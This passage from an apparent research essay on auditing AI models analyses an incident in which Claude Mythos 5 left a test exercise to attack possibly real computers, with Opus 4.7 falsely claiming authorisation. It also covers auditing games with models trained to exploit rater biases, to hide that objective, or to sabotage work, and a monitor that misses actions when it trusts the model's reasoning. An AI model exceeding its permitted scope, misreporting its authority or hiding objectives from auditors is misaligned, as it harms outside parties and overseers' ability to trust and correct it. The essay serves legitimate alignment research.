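Signs that the target might be real mostly didn't change whether Claude Mythos 5, the system in the most serious incident, went outside the exercise. At the point where it was about to commit to a harmful plan, these signs raised the share of continuations in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it went outside the exercise in about 45% of continuations with or without the signs.

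This counts heavily against the July account, though someone could still defend it. A system can write that a target might be real and think it very unlikely. When asked for a probability, Mythos 5 gave 5%. Suppose that finishing the task is worth 1 unit to it and that harming an outsider is as bad as losing L units. It should carry on if 0.05 × L is less than 1, which means L is below 20. But when the questioner asked why it was carrying on, Mythos 5 lowered its figure to 1 or 2%. At 1%, L could be anything up to 100, and the same conduct looks much more careful. In 56% of exchanges like this one, it fell back on saying there was no risk, and in only 7% did it stop or do less. Its estimate seems to follow from its decision to carry on. If so, the estimate can't explain that decision.

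The same kind of experiment gave different results for different systems:

| System | What the researchers added | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Signs that the computers were real | It left the exercise about as often as before |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the computer was on the public internet | It never continued by its original route, but in 22% of cases looked for a simulated substitute |
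| An unreleased research system | A sentence in its own reasoning stating that the target was real | It stopped every time, compared with 14% after a neutral sentence |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | It engaged with the target in 67% of cases, compared with 69% before |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice forbidding access | It engaged in 23% of cases, mostly only to read |

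Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real but assumed that the exercise covered it. A mistaken belief about permission fits its conduct fairly well, but it is an odd sort of belief. When asked whether it had authorisation, Opus 4.7 answered yes 75% of the time, but when then asked who had granted it, it conceded every time that it had no authorisation.

The evidence for a fault in the procedure is also good. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the original had received during the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the original had clearly drawn that conclusion at about 1% of its steps. So the model could recognise the evidence, but rarely did so during the task. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped it 90% of the time when that was the last thing it had read, but 40% of the time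 when it had taken three more turns since. That looks more like a tendency to continue whatever it is already doing than like a belief or a value.

Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's internal activity with a tool that turns it into prose. It found signs of "this is real" at 44 of the 234 steps where the model wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. The tool's output can include fabrications, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

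Taking a system's stated beliefs at face value can cause a monitor to miss problems. An automated monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning flagged about 1% of its actions in the incident. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

Another comparison could better distinguish these readings. In all these experiments, the system had to estimate the probability of harm itself, so its biases could affect the answer. Researchers could instead fix the probability by telling the system, in a sealed environment, that one in ten of the computers it can reach, chosen at random, belongs to an outsider and was included by mistake. They could then vary the harm from a stray log entry to the loss of medical records. As the harm grows, a careful system with a false belief should stop, while one with too little concern would continue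 for longer or never stop. Running the test both at the start of a task and after hundreds of the system's own actions would show how much of the problem comes from a tendency to continue what it has been doing.

The weakness of this test is that the system may not treat what it reads as real, and in a sealed environment it would be right. Anthropic had this problem when it recreated the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with about a third for two newer systems, but every time it had correctly written that the situation was fake in some way. Anthropic has arranged for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to investigate the incidents with access to the records and to staff.

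### Finding an objective that somebody planted

Nobody knows the right answer in a case like this, so researchers also practise on systems in which they have planted faults. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a language model to exploit the errors of the automated rater that scores answers during training, and asked four teams to find this secret objective.

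The training had three parts. The system first learned, from invented documents, that raters have about fifty biases, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes or for needless decimal places. Further training rewarded it for exploiting most of these biases, but left out five. Finally, it learned not to admit any of this. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) later repeated all three parts on another network with simpler methods.

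The five omitted biases serve the same purpose as the 90 sentences that Evans's speaker was never taught. A system with a separate habit for each rewarded bias should ignore them, while a system that does whatever its training text says raters like should exploit them too. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the system did exploit them, which is good evidence for one general disposition. They also found an internal feature that was active while the system exploited many of the biases, as we would expect if these behaviors had a common cause. But the feature was also active on chemistry and other technical text, and its activity alone doesn't show that the behaviors depend on it.

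Three of the four teams in the original game found the objective. They had the network's weights and training data, and used a mix of searches through the data, unusual prompts and tools for labelling internal activity. The fourth team could only talk to the system and did not find the objective.

Later tests mostly replace the human teams with AI agents, which can play the same game many times without remembering the answer. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic tested one agent on the system from the original game and another on ten planted behaviours. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues hid three systems trained to sabotage Anthropic's work in a group of five. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 systems, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and let an agent make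 ten guesses about each system.

| Test | Auditor | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Four human teams | 3 of 4 |
| The same game | One AI agent | 13% of attempts |
| The same game | Many agents with pooled findings | 42% of attempts |
| Ten planted behaviours | An agent that holds many conversations | 7 of 10 |
| Three saboteurs among five systems | A researcher with an agent | All five sorted correctly |
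| Three saboteurs among five systems | The agent's own report and scores | 1 of 3 saboteurs |
| *AuditBench* | An agent that can only converse | 35.5% of attempts |
| *AuditBench* | An agent with the best added tool | 58.0% of attempts |

The saboteurs made no effort to hide, which helps explain the perfect score. The agent had recorded clear examples from all three, but its summary of thousands of conversations left out the examples from two. The researcher caught these two by reading the most suspicious conversations.

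In *AuditBench*, the agent's success depended heavily on how a system had learned its behaviour. Some systems learned from documents that described the behaviour, and others from example conversations that displayed it. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% of the time with the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Two systems that flatter their users can therefore differ in whether they also store a description of themselves as flatterers. Many auditing tools are good at extracting that description, but an aim that arose by accident in ordinary training may not come with one.

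When an auditor wins one of these games, the answer matches what the trainers put in. The auditor has found a real disposition, because the trainers instilled it and the system behaves that way. But the win doesn't show that the system divides into an objective and everything else in only one way. Like o3's late checkpoint, the system from the original game might want approval for its own sake, or it might treat the raters as the authority on good answers. Both descriptions predict that it will put chocolate in recipes, and a judge with the answer key would probably accept either.

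Auditors can also report objectives that nobody planted. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an automated auditor read answers that Llama-70B, an ordinary network, gave under a prompt forbidding it to deny having a goal. The auditor correctly reported no hidden quirk in only 8% of cases, and usually reported a goal of keeping users engaged. With two other prompts, it was correct about half the time. The goal it reported is vague enough to fit most chatbots, and a test that includes only systems with planted goals would not reveal the mistake.

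### What an auditor can still claim

Suppose that no signature ever settles the division. An auditor can still report what a system did over a stated range of situations, which requires no decomposition at all. If it takes no harmful action in 150 independent runs, then its true rate q in situations of that kind is probably below 2%, because

(1 − q)¹⁵⁰ = 0.05

when q is about 0.02. Any higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing a clean record. The limit isn't very reassuring. Two of the saboteurs that Treutlein and colleagues trained committed blatant sabotage in fewer than 1% of their responses on ordinary customers' coding work, and a system with a rate of exactly 1% would get through 150 runs unnoticed 22% of the time. It also covers only that kind of situation. Anthropic had never tested its systems on an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals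 about whether it was real.

An auditor can also report invariants, which are findings that hold under every description still in contention. One for Mythos 5 is that once it is committed to a task, ambiguous signs that its environment is real are not enough to stop it. This is true whether it has false beliefs, biased reasoning or little concern for outsiders. Developers can therefore take precautions, such as sealing the test environment and repeating the task's limits often, without first settling what Mythos 5 believed.

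Other findings depend on assumptions that the auditor can name. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) proposes making this a rule for research on the insides of networks. An *identification assumption* is a condition that must hold for the evidence to support a particular causal claim. For example, if removing part of a network changes its answers, we can conclude that the answers normally depend on that part only if the removal didn't disturb anything else. Lin and Liu want researchers to state whether they are making a causal claim, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test each main assumption or state what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed.

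A review of ten well-known papers found that none had a section on such assumptions. Six discussed them in part and four not at all. Five papers treated a good score on some measure as support for a causal claim without distinguishing the score from the claim, and three more did so with caveats. The two that did distinguish them were both studies of how such measures fail. The parasitic maps that made a verb depend on gender illustrate the danger, since they also scored well.

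Ten hand-picked papers, graded by one person, can't establish how common the problem is. Lin and Liu also had two people grade 30 papers, and again no paper had such a section. But the graders saw only titles, abstracts and a few publication details, where one wouldn't be expected, so this adds little. The case for disclosure doesn't really depend on the counts, because readers who don't know a claim's assumptions can't tell what would overturn it.

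Anthropic's assessment already does much of what Lin and Liu ask, since it lists the limits of each method. Here is how its main finding about Mythos 5 might look with the assumptions attached:

| Assumption | Evidence for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The added signs changed what the system took its surroundings to be | It wrote much more often that the target might be real | Its estimate of the probability stayed close to zero |
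| They changed nothing else that affects its choices | None reported | The signs also made it suspect a test |
| Short continuations represent a run of many hours | Similar results at two points in the run | Different conduct when the whole run is repeated |

If all three hold, Mythos 5's beliefs about its surroundings had little influence on its behavior at the levels of doubt the signs produced. The plain statement did stop it from continuing by its original route, so the finding doesn't extend to cases where it was certain.

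The claim that "the error was only one of belief" is much stronger than any of these. It implies that the system would have behaved well with a true belief, and that it formed its false belief by a sound procedure from poor evidence. In the July account, Mythos 5 did not follow a sound procedure. For Opus 4.7, an auditor could fairly say that a clear notice forbidding access prevents most of the harmful conduct. That finding is useful, but it leaves open whether Opus 4.7 had a belief about permission before anybody asked.

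The claim that "the goal has been removed" is also weaker. Training changes the whole network, and harmful behavior can stop because the goal is gone, because the system now expects the behavior to fail, or because something else overrides the goal, as Leela's preference for safe moves overrides its look-ahead. An auditor who has seen only an improvement in behavior should report only that, along with the situations in which it appeared. Even "we found no hidden goal" needs the same care, because auditors' success rates can be as low as 13% and depend on how the system acquired the goal.

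### Retraining after the audit

Whether the division is natural or conventional largely doesn't matter for auditing a system that will stay as it is and do the kind of work on which auditors tested it. The operator needs to know how often the system does harm and which safeguards work. Some researchers are content with any explanation that lets them predict and control a network, and an audit of such a system seems to need nothing more.

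But developers often audit a system to decide how to change it, and retraining can change a belief just as the warning about the customer's files did. Suppose a system attacks an outside computer to finish a task worth 1 unit. It may put the probability that the computer is real at 0.01 and the harm of attacking a real one at 50, or it may put the probability at 0.5 and the harm at 1. The expected loss is 0.5 on either reading, so the system attacks. If the developers then train it to recognise real computers and its probability rises to 0.9, the expected loss rises to 45 on the first reading, and the system stops. On the second reading the loss rises only to 0.9, and the system still attacks.

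The evidence about Mythos 5 suggests that this training might achieve even less. Fresh copies already recognised most of the evidence, so training the system to recognise it might barely change its behaviour in a long run. Anthropic's experiment used different training, which included tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and rewarded the system only for accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the average score for biased reasoning was 5.2 partway through Mythos 5's training, 4.1 in the released version and 2.8 in a version trained on more tasks designed to teach appropriate boundaries. Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to leave early versions of such tasks out of the released system's training. The improvement could come from fairer reasoning, more concern about harm or greater readiness to give up, and these could lead to different behaviour in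 a task where giving up is itself harmful.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example of two readings that agree only on some data. A network translates English into Spanish, where "the doctor" has to be masculine or feminine. In its training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One neuron makes the translation masculine, and we could say that it detects doctors or that it detects men. Both readings fit all the training data and let an engineer control the output. If the neuron detects doctors, the network is biased and switching the neuron off may help, but if it detects men, switching it off makes the network worse at translating sentences about men. To find out which it detects, an engineer has to test the network on sentences outside the training data, such as ones about male nurses and female doctors.

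Retraining can also make an auditor's methods stop working without changing what they were meant to measure. Before the last stage of training in the replication of the hidden-objective game, the system often revealed its objective under pressure. Afterwards it almost never did, but it exploited the raters' biases as much as before. An auditor who tracked the objective through confessions would have concluded that the training had removed it. Marks and colleagues had also got information out of their system by having it complete a third-person sentence about "the assistant", which worked in 11.4% of samples. Sheshadri and colleagues found that this hardly ever worked on their system after the final training.

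Developers should repeat the audit after every round of training, which meets the objection for any question about how the new system behaves. Repeated audits can't help them choose the training, because the results arrive after they have chosen. They could train several copies in different ways and audit each, as Anthropic did with two versions of Mythos 5. But Anthropic's alignment tests at the time showed only a small difference between the two, and it released the version without the extra tasks because employees found it much more usable.

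A defender of prediction and control can accept all this and treat the effects of retraining as more things to predict. That seems right, but the auditor then has to test those effects. Anthropic, reporting on AI agents that train other systems out of bad behaviour, acknowledges that it didn't check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. An auditor in that position can vouch only for the version that was tested.
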